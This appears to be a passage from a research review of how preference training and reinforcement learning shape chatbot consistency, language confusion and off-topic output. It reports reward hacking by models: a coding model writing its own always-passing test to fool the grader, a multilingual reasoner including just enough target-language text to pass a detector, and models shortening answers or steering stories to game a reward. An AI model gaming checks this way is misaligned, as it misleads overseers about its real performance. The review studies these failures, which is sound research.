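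Stronger models were more reliable when they got the full instruction at once, but about as unreliable as the others when it came in pieces. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to make them unreliable.

Random token sampling explains only part of the unreliability. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it received the full instruction at once, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when the instruction came in pieces. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve at all when the instruction came in pieces. Even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0, unreliability stayed around 30 points. Models can still vary slightly at temperature 0, and a small early difference can change the rest of the conversation.

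Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating what the user had said. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the chatbot received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, with earlier pieces repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| In pieces, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

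In the last row, GPT-4o eventually received the same list as in the second row but scored 14 points lower. The only difference was the conversation before the list, including GPT-4o's own earlier answers. This supports one of Laban and Hayashi's explanations, that chatbots rely too heavily on their previous attempts. Laban and Hayashi also found that chatbots answered too early, paid too little attention to the middle of the conversation, and wrote long replies full of assumptions that they later treated as the user's requirements.

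These results show that the problem can remain after a developer's full training process, but they do not show whether preference training makes it better or worse. Preference training could plausibly contribute to it because it tends to make answers longer, and longer answers in this study contained more assumptions. Judges who compare single replies may also prefer a complete answer over a reply that asks for more detail, even though asking would lead to a better result several turns later. Testing this would require running the experiment on an SFT model and the preference-trained model made from it.

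In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute that unreliability explains the drop in performance. They attribute the drop mainly to a gap between what the user means and what the model understands, and say that a method based on this idea greatly reduces it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Laban and Hayashi define unreliability as how much the scores vary, and misunderstanding the user could cause that variation. Laban and Hayashi also found that most of the models' ability remained intact.

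Even frontier models still do worse when information arrives over several turns, according to Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) in *Found in Conversation*. To address this, they use two copies of the same model. The teacher copy receives all the information in a single message, while the other receives it over a conversation and learns to respond like the teacher. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their single-message performance on multi-turn tasks.

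Like Ghost Attention, this method uses what the model can do with an easier prompt to improve what it does with a harder one, without comparisons or a stronger teacher. Its success suggests that the models already had most of the ability they needed.

### Rewarding consistency directly

Ordinary preference training rewards consistency only if judges notice it. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rewarded consistency directly. They trained models to play three kinds of people: a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient with a mental health condition. Researchers use such simulated people to train and test other chatbots.

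Without this training, a simulated patient with depression might become cheerful after a single supportive message. Abdulhai and colleagues partly blame RLHF, because it encourages chatbots to be upbeat and helpful. A chatbot that is normally consistent in its cheerfulness can therefore be inconsistent when playing an unhappy character.

They scored conversations in three ways, using another language model as the judge:

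- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of messages that fit the character's description.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of messages that contradict none of the character's earlier ones.
- Q&A consistency is how often the answers to questions about the character, inferred from the conversation so far, match the description.

These scores can differ widely. As a chat partner, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.99 out of 1 for line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency. It almost never contradicted itself, yet more than a third of its messages didn't fit the character. Counting contradictions between messages, as the studies of older chatbots did, would have missed most of these mismatches.

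Abdulhai and colleagues then trained this model with PPO, using the judge's verdict on whether each message fit the description as the reward. The training used whole conversations, so it rewarded staying in character even after many turns. PPO did better than both SFT and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad.

Compared with the starting model, PPO raised prompt-to-line consistency by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. If the starting scores match those from a larger set of conversations in the same study, scores rose from about 0.62 to 0.98, from about 0.66 to 0.90 and from about 0.82 to 0.99, respectively. Consistency also stayed high as conversations got longer.

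The researchers trained the model on the same kind of score they used to test it, so the gains may partly reflect what the judge tends to score highly. However, the judge agreed with human raters in roughly 77–80% of cases, more often than the raters agreed with each other, and a small human evaluation also found an improvement. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats a character as fixed, so it may penalise a patient who has a good reason to feel better.

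The training also doesn't directly show how to make an assistant more consistent, because it changed only the simulated user. It does show that reinforcement learning can improve consistency over a long conversation when the reward measures consistency.

Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, trained an assistant to look back at the conversation before answering. For example, when a customer asks whether a membership discount applies to a booking, details such as the discount rule, the price and the branch may be scattered over earlier messages. The model learns to copy those messages into its reasoning and then work out the answer.

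Pang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B and conversations of 8 to 32 turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked out the smallest set of earlier messages needed for each answer and wrote the reasoning. The model first learned to imitate these examples through SFT. It then went through GRPO, with a reward that added together scores for correct formatting, for recalling the right messages, and for an answer close in meaning to the reference. The recall score was

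2.5 × (needed messages that the model recalled / all messages that were needed or recalled) − 1.25

If an answer needs three messages and the model recalls exactly those, the model scores 1.25. If it recalls two of them and one irrelevant message, the fraction is 2/4 and the score is 0. The model therefore can't score well by copying the whole conversation.

| Version | Needed messages recalled (%) | Correct answers (%) |
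|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5 | 78.9 |
| Without written reasoning | 89.1 | 76.0 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 85.3 | 74.1 |
| Without SFT | 81.0 | 72.2 |

The version without SFT seems to have relied on prompting alone. If so, SFT added about 4 points to recall and 2 to accuracy, and reinforcement learning added another 7 to recall and 5 to accuracy. The second gain comes from a fairly direct comparison before and after reinforcement learning. But the reward was based on reference answers rather than preference comparisons, and the tests measured whether answers were correct, not whether they agreed with the model's earlier ones.

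Failure to recall a needed message still accounted for 23.5% of errors at 8 turns and 35.9% at 32 turns. At every length, however, the most common error was giving a wrong answer despite having the right messages. When Pang and colleagues used the method as a prompting strategy for three commercial models, without training them, accuracy in conversations of 24 turns or more rose by about 2 to 3 points.

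## Answers in the wrong language

Software can detect when a chatbot answers a Korean question in English, so researchers can measure this kind of off-topic output without a human or AI judge, whose tastes could bias the results. Researchers have also trained the same base model in several ways and measured the failure after each stage. Such comparisons are rare in studies of other off-topic output.

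### How the test works

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, give examples of varying severity. Asked in Japanese for an article about rowing exercise, Llama 3 70B wrote the whole article in English. Mixtral 8x7B switched from Chinese to German partway through an answer about the uses of oil. Cohere's Command R used the English word "would" in the middle of a sentence in an otherwise Korean text about digital citizenship.

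Their benchmark has about 7,100 prompts and covers 15 languages. In the monolingual setting, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in it. In the cross-lingual setting, the user writes in English but asks for a reply in another language, for example with "Respond in French". The benchmark has two main scores:

- The line-level pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language.
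- The word-level pass rate is the share of those passing answers that also contain no stray foreign words.

For languages such as Korean and Arabic, the word test checks for English dictionary words. For languages written in the Latin alphabet, it checks only for characters from other scripts, so it would miss an English word in a French answer.

A fluent Korean answer on the wrong subject passes both tests. Some foreign words are legitimate, such as "Python" in a Hebrew programming lesson, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Confusion Gate* that rule-based detectors struggle to tell these words from errors. If the user mixes languages, the right language for the reply can be unclear, a problem that *OLA* (2026) studies separately.

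### English-only and multilingual training

The base version of Llama 2 70B passed the monolingual line test 97.5% of the time, but the chat version passed only 48.3% of the time, and never for Korean. Llama 2-Chat had extensive preference training. So did InstructGPT, which also sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages. The drop in Llama 2's pass rate could have come from SFT rather than preference training.

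To separate the stages, Marchisio and colleagues started from the base version of Command R and ran SFT followed by preference training, once with English data only and once with a multilingual mixture. Non-English data made up 10% of the mixture's SFT data and half of its preference data.

| Training | Monolingual, line level (%) | Cross-lingual, line level (%) | Monolingual, word level (%) | Cross-lingual, word level (%) |
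|---|---|---|---|---|
| English SFT | 77.8 | 78.3 | 96.2 | 91.7 |
| English SFT, then preference training | 74.3 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 87.4 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 78.2 | 95.5 | 90.0 |
| Multilingual SFT, then preference training | 98.9 | 89.4 | 93.4 | 86.9 |

In the monolingual setting, English-only preference training made the problem worse. The line-level pass rate fell from 59.6% to 46.0% for Hindi and from 64.0% to 51.0% for Turkish. One possible reason is that comparisons between English answers to English prompts never include an answer in the wrong language, so a model can't learn from them to avoid one. Adding a small share of multilingual demonstrations nearly eliminated line-level errors before preference training began.

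In the cross-lingual setting, preference training raised the line-level pass rate by 7 points with English data and 11 with the multilingual mixture. Marchisio and colleagues point out that the prompts in this setting are in English, so learning to follow English instructions such as "Reply in French" may matter most. This is some evidence that preference training makes a model better at doing what users ask.

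However, the word-level pass rate fell after preference training in all four comparisons. Because that rate covers only answers that passed the line test, multiplying it by the line-level pass rate gives the share of answers that passed both. The table below averages this share across the six languages with both scores (Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese).

| Training | Monolingual, passed both tests (%) | Cross-lingual, passed both tests (%) |
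|---|---|---|
| English SFT | 64 | 70 |
| English SFT, then preference training | 57 | 75 |
| Multilingual SFT | 94 | 74 |
| Multilingual SFT, then preference training | 93 | 79 |

Preference training therefore gave a net improvement of about 5 points in the cross-lingual setting, despite the extra stray words. In the monolingual setting, it lowered scores by 7 points with English data and made little difference with the multilingual mixture. When Marchisio and colleagues repeated their tests on finished models, average scores typically varied by no more than 1.5 points, so the 7-point drop is unlikely to be sampling noise.

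The researchers tentatively suggest that preference training makes common words from its examples less likely, which leaves rarer tokens relatively more likely. But the word test looks for English words, so making common English words less likely should reduce these errors unless rarer English words replace them. Longer answers may also contribute, since one stray word makes the whole answer fail, although the researchers cut every answer off at 100 tokens.

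The base model did better than all four trained versions when its prompt included five example questions and answers. Its line-level pass rates were 99.0% in the monolingual setting and 95.0% in the cross-lingual one, with almost no stray words. The examples were in languages other than the one it had to write in, so it wasn't just copying their language. Much of the ability to choose the right language was present before fine-tuning.

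Sampling temperature also matters. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 cut the finished Command R's monolingual word-level pass rate from 96.3% to 86.5%. But low temperatures don't always solve the problem, because the wrong-language token is sometimes the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues found that this was true at 57% of the points where Qwen3-8B switched language, although a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time.

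### Penalising answers in the wrong language

*Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2025) suggested that models mix languages because ordinary training has no explicit penalty for it. The paper tracked the loss of two families of small models, SmolLM2 and OLMo 2, on all-Korean and mixed-language answers during pretraining. The loss fell steadily on both kinds of answer, meaning both became more probable, much as preferred and rejected answers did in the original ORPO experiment. This is weak evidence about the cause, because mixed answers contain a lot of ordinary Korean and would become more probable as a model learned Korean.

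A second experiment tested the penalty directly. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of the models on about 10,000 Korean prompts, each with a preferred Korean answer and a rejected English one. SFT used only the Korean answers, while DPO and ORPO used both. ORPO's penalty shrinks as the Korean answer's odds grow relative to the English answer's. If both answers have a probability of 0.4, their odds are equal and the penalty is 0.69. If training lowers the English answer's probability to 0.05, the Korean answer's odds are 12.7 times as high and the penalty falls to 0.08. Lee and colleagues weighted the penalty by 0.1, so it would add 0.069 to the SFT loss in the first case and 0.008 in the second.

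The table shows the share of answers in which more than 90% of sentences were at least 90% Korean. This threshold is more lenient than Marchisio and colleagues' tests, so the scores aren't comparable.

| Model and temperature | Before (%) | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | ORPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, 0.7 | 92.6 | 99.8 | 92.3 | 99.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, 1.2 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 90.5 | 99.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 0.7 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 92.7 | 99.7 |
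| OLMo 2 7B, 1.2 | 0.5 | 96.8 | 52.1 | 96.8 |

SFT on the Korean answers alone did almost exactly as well as ORPO, and both did far better than no further training. Lee and colleagues present the results as support for preference-based training, and ORPO's penalty did affect the models' probabilities, since ORPO produced the largest gap in loss between Korean and mixed-language answers. But SFT already scored close to 100% in most tests, so there was little room for this to improve the output.

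DPO did much worse at high temperatures. Lee and colleagues did not investigate this in depth. One possible reason is that DPO's loss can fall when the English answer becomes less probable, even if the Korean answer doesn't become more probable. ORPO includes the ordinary SFT loss, so it always trains the model to write the Korean answer.

### A wider comparison in 2026

In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the same three methods on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. All four were finished chatbots, so the results show how well each method repairs a chatbot, not what happens when preference training first follows SFT. An answer passed only if it contained no wrong-language words. The researchers scored answers twice, once allowing English words and once counting them as errors. They also measured average accuracy on tests of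 knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

| Training | Passed, English allowed (%) | Accuracy, English allowed (%) | Passed, English counted as an error (%) | Accuracy, English counted as an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| SFT | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

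With English allowed, SFT cut failures by about three quarters and DPO by about half, but SFT lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points and DPO by only 2. Lee and colleagues had found no significant loss of accuracy from SFT or ORPO, but they tested only Korean multiple-choice questions.

Under the stricter rule, SFT did worse than no training, while DPO and ORPO helped. The comparison may be unfair. SFT's accuracy on every test is identical under both rules, which suggests that Choo and colleagues scored the same SFT model twice. The DPO and ORPO scores differ, as they would if the researchers had retrained those models to reject answers containing English. SFT might have done better if its demonstrations had contained no English words.

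Choo and colleagues' own method, token-level policy optimization (TLPO), trains only at the point where an answer first switches language. It takes the model's 16 most probable tokens there and checks whether each leads to text in the wrong language. Suppose the answer should be in Korean and there are only three candidates: two Korean tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a Ukrainian one with 0.3. TLPO would push the Korean tokens up with strengths of 0.36 and 0.14 and the Ukrainian one down with 0.5. The upward pushes keep the ratio of the original probabilities, which helps preserve the model's choice between valid words.

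TLPO matched SFT's pass rate when English was allowed, and it lost almost no accuracy. It uses a program to check each token instead of comparing answers, so its success isn't evidence for preference training. The result does suggest that DPO and ORPO lose some accuracy because they penalise whole answers for a few wrong words. TLPO depends on locating the error, which is much harder when an answer is fluent but doesn't address the question.

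### Mixed languages in reasoning models

Reinforcement learning can also introduce the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a base model with GRPO and no SFT. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The rewards covered only the format and the correctness of the final answer, so mixing languages did not lower the reward if the answer was still right. Zhang and colleagues add that models tend to reason less well in languages with little training data, so rewarding only correct answers can encourage them to switch languages.

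For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek rewarded its model according to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, so 180 out of 200 words would earn a reward of 0.9. The reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. The company also removed mixed-language reasoning from the data for a later round of SFT.

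These measures did not solve the problem for every language. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, acknowledge that R1 might reason and reply in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese. They suggest this may be because its base model's training data was mostly in English and Chinese.

A model rewarded through automatic language detection can also learn to satisfy the detector without fixing the problem. *Think Natively* (2025) proposes a stricter reward, which is 0 if the software finds only the user's language in both the reasoning and the answer, and −1 otherwise. Its method, M-Thinker, also rewards reasoning that agrees with a good English version. But *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that when a stronger judge model scored this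 agreement, M-Thinker often produced poor reasoning full of Chinese and English words. It seemed to have learned to include just enough of the target language to pass the check.

Choo and colleagues tried GRPO with a reward of +1 for an answer free of language errors and −1 otherwise, but left it out of their comparison because the answers became steadily shorter during training. A shorter answer has fewer words that could be in the wrong language, so a model can earn the +1 more often by writing less.

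## Off-topic output that preference training creates

Human preferences, and rewards meant to approximate them, can be as easy to satisfy in unwanted ways as a language detector. In the cases below, training raised a score or lowered a loss as intended, but the model learned to write something users hadn't asked for.

### A reward that favours an irrelevant feature

In November 2025, after users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for the check to include both words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

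The creatures appeared in metaphors, so a reply could answer the question properly and still mention a goblin that had nothing to do with the topic. This is a mild form of off-topic output, and OpenAI didn't find it alarming at first. It became much more common with GPT-5.4.

"Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, described a mentor who makes "playful use of language". This prompt explains some of the whimsy, but not why it grew from one model to the next.

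OpenAI then compared the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. This looks like the same carry-over between prompts that occurs in SFT. OpenAI also described a possible feedback loop in which developers reuse the model's outputs as SFT demonstrations, which strengthens the habit. GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many references to goblins and gremlins, as well as references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI did not measure how much this loop contributed.

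OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained from the start without the faulty reward, so it is unclear how well the more permanent fixes worked.

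In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned small open models on answers containing the word "Goblin" under one system prompt, then tested them under others. They repeated this with 15 training prompts and three other habits, such as flattering the user. Habits tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. The correlation between this distance and the narrowness of the spread averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

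The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" let the goblins spread widely. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no system prompt.

| Model | Training | Goblin rate, training prompt (%) | Goblin rate, other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | SFT | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT with penalty | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 60.1 | 50.5 |
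| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT with penalty | 64.0 | 6.1 |

Mixing the original model's own answers into the training data worked about as well as the penalty. Zhao and colleagues also found that if a model first learned the goblin habit without a system prompt, later goblin training under another prompt spread much more to other prompts. The gap in goblin rates between the training prompt and other prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. This fits OpenAI's feedback loop, since goblins in general SFT data could have helped the Nerdy habit spread.

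The Nerdy reward targeted a personality and did not come from ordinary human comparisons, so the goblins are only indirect evidence about preference training. But verbal tics can also appear in preference-learning experiments. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, opened nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately", followed by phrases such as "I must inform you". Many of these responses were truthful, which suggests the model had learned an opening that scored well whatever came after it. The Llama models had milder habits, such as formulaic closing questions.

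Reward models can also react to wording that doesn't affect the meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to find small paraphrases that reverse a reward model's preference. To fix this, it proposes breaking the model's internal activity into simpler features and intervening on the unstable ones.

### A reward with the wrong sign

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used RLHF to train GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. They had labellers choose the best of four continuations each time and instructed them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative.

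During one run, a bug flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labellers would have liked least. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually produce incoherent text. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was to keep the penalty working as intended. In the notation used earlier, training maximised the average of

−r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

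The model therefore kept writing natural language, but it soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening.

The formula for the best possible chatbot shows how a rare kind of text can become most of the output if the reward's sign is flipped. Suppose the reference model writes explicit continuations 1% of the time and the reward model scores them 5 points below the others. With β = 0.5 and the correct sign, they would almost disappear. If the sign is flipped, their odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and they make up 99.6% of the output.

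Correcting the code fixes this fault, but someone has to notice it first. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop the training, as workers on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord, but they did not test this.

Mislabelled comparisons are a partial version of the same fault, because each one rewards the worse answer. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests their effect by randomly flipping some of the labels before running DPO. The win rates below are against a model trained with DPO on the correct labels. The weighted method applies most of its corrections to pairs with flipped labels.

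| Labels flipped (%) | Ordinary DPO, win rate (%) | Weighted DPO, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.9 | 53.4 |
| 30 | 34.5 | 55.1 |

The weighting more than made up for the flipped labels. However, the flips were random, whereas real labellers may make the same mistake repeatedly. A win rate also doesn't show whether the worse answers were off-topic.

### A reward pushed too far

A reward with the right sign can still lead to off-topic text if training optimises it too hard. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally over-optimised a model against a reward for positive sentiment. Janus first described the case in a 2022 blog post. Descriptions of wedding parties scored especially well, so the model learned to steer every text towards one. This is one of the clearest cases of reward training making a model ignore its prompt, although the tests used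 only prompts from a fiction dataset.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the KL penalty, using a reward from a program that detected whether Amazon reviews were positive. Given a passage about a woman's love for a man, the model continued with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" In these writing tasks, the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, while labellers judged only its style.

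In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how over-optimisation develops. Repeatedly asking people to rate answers would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised chatbots against the smaller models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold reward.

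At first, both scores rose. Later, the smaller reward model's score kept rising while the gold reward fell. For PPO, the gold reward followed the formula

gold reward = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained chatbot and its starting point. The constant a controls the early gains, and b controls how quickly further training erodes them. Both depend on the reward model. The following values illustrate the shape of the curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4.

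| KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 225 | 15.0 | −1.2 |

The gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20. At a divergence of 148, the chatbot is no better than when it started, and beyond that it is worse. Gao and colleagues also tested rejection sampling, where the gold reward rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

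Gao and colleagues think random errors in the reward model explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the reward model's score, but that such errors alone wouldn't make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring them higher even when the extra length doesn't help. In other InstructGPT experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. The wedding parties may have a similar explanation, since a wedding can make some stories happier but isn't a sensible ending for every story.

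Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Developers therefore can't use Gao and colleagues' results to calculate how many comparisons they need for a given amount of training.

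In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It could keep the chatbot from moving far past the peak, but it didn't raise the gold reward at any given distance from the starting point. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Collecting new comparisons as the chatbot changes should help more. If training covers the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula from Gao and colleagues predicts an additional gold reward of b × d × log k. In the example above, two rounds would raise the gold reward at a KL divergence of 20 from 1.8 to 3.0. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

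DPO is also vulnerable to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits the win rates of models trained with DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested their penalty on a different kind of reward problem. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to write code, and the model could fool the grader by writing its own test that always passed. The table shows results under the system prompt used for training.

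| Training | Correct solutions (%) | Solutions that fooled the grader (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO | 45.4 | 49.8 |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with Zhao and colleagues' penalty | 44.2 | 0.2 |

The ordinary penalty stopped the cheating but also prevented much of the learning. The new penalty stopped nearly all the cheating and seems to have kept most of the gain, although accuracy varied by several points between runs. Nobody has shown that it would prevent output like the wedding parties, where the reward came from a model of human preferences.

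Another option is to change the reward during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds written penalties as training goes on. In creative writing, a penalty added at step 15 targeted "garbled or nonsensical text fragments", including stray foreign characters mid-sentence. Another, added at step 25, targeted stories of well over 2,000 words with unnecessary scenes and epilogues. A preference reward had failed to discourage both problems.

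Developers can miss this kind of failure if they watch only the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions by searching. It could earn separate points for searching, adding citations that looked well supported, and using the right format. Its reward stayed at about 0.50 while its score for exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The problem recurred even with the maximum length doubled, and the cause turned out to be the structure of the reward. This reward did not come from human comparisons, but the case shows why developers need to test answer quality separately.

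### Probability that moves to a third answer

The DPO loss depends on how much the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected answer's. The loss can decrease even when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The table shows two possible results of training on one pair, with β = 0.5.

| Answer | Before DPO (%) | Intended result (%) | Displaced result (%) |
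|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 50 | 72.7 | 30 |
| Rejected | 30 | 7.3 | 3 |
| All others | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| **DPO loss** | **0.69** | **0.34** | **0.34** |

In both results, the preferred answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in the last column, the model gives some other answer two thirds of the time, and the loss doesn't depend on what that answer is.

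*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can keep falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer's probability. Cutting a rejected answer's probability from 2% to 1% reduces the loss as much as doubling a preferred answer's from 40% to 80%. If the combined probability of the two answers falls, other answers must become more likely, and these could include off-topic ones.

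In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. They consider it benign if the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To find out where the probability goes, they trained models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. After a round of SFT, they ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating the experiment with ten different prompts.

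| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word, before and at its lowest | Words with the opposite or a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |

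The last case is benign because the probability went mainly to variants such as lowercase "yes". The first is much stranger because training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

Razin and colleagues explain this through the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent tokens. Training on a pair favours tokens that lie in the direction from the rejected token's numbers to the preferred token's. Suppose a single number measures how negative a word is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.5. The direction from "Never" to "No" is −0.5. Multiplying this by each word's number gives the change in its score:

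- "Yes" gains 0.5.
- "No" loses 0.5.
- "Never" loses 0.75.

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has become more likely relative to both. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, so the favoured direction can also point towards words unrelated to either answer.

The same thing happened with whole answers when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Each chatbot wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model ranked refusals above answers that complied. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so neither showed the chatbot a compliant answer to avoid. On the training requests, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell similarly on new requests.

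To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues developed a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each answer, they add up the lists of numbers that the model computes while processing it, giving a total P for the preferred answer and R for the rejected one. The score is

CHES = P · R − P · P

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A higher score means the model represents the answers more similarly. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the groups with higher scores caused a larger fall in the probability of preferred answers. In the groups with low scores, preferred answers became more probable. Simply counting the differences in wording did not predict this.

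Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusals fell again when more were kept. The filter therefore has to discard most of the data, which could be a drawback for a chatbot that has to learn many tasks.

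A change to the loss can also help. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks at preferred answers whose probability fell during the first pass through the data. Under DPO, 99.63% of these answers kept losing probability in each of the next three passes. Under SquaredPO, which pulls an answer back more strongly as its probability falls, only 4.21% did.

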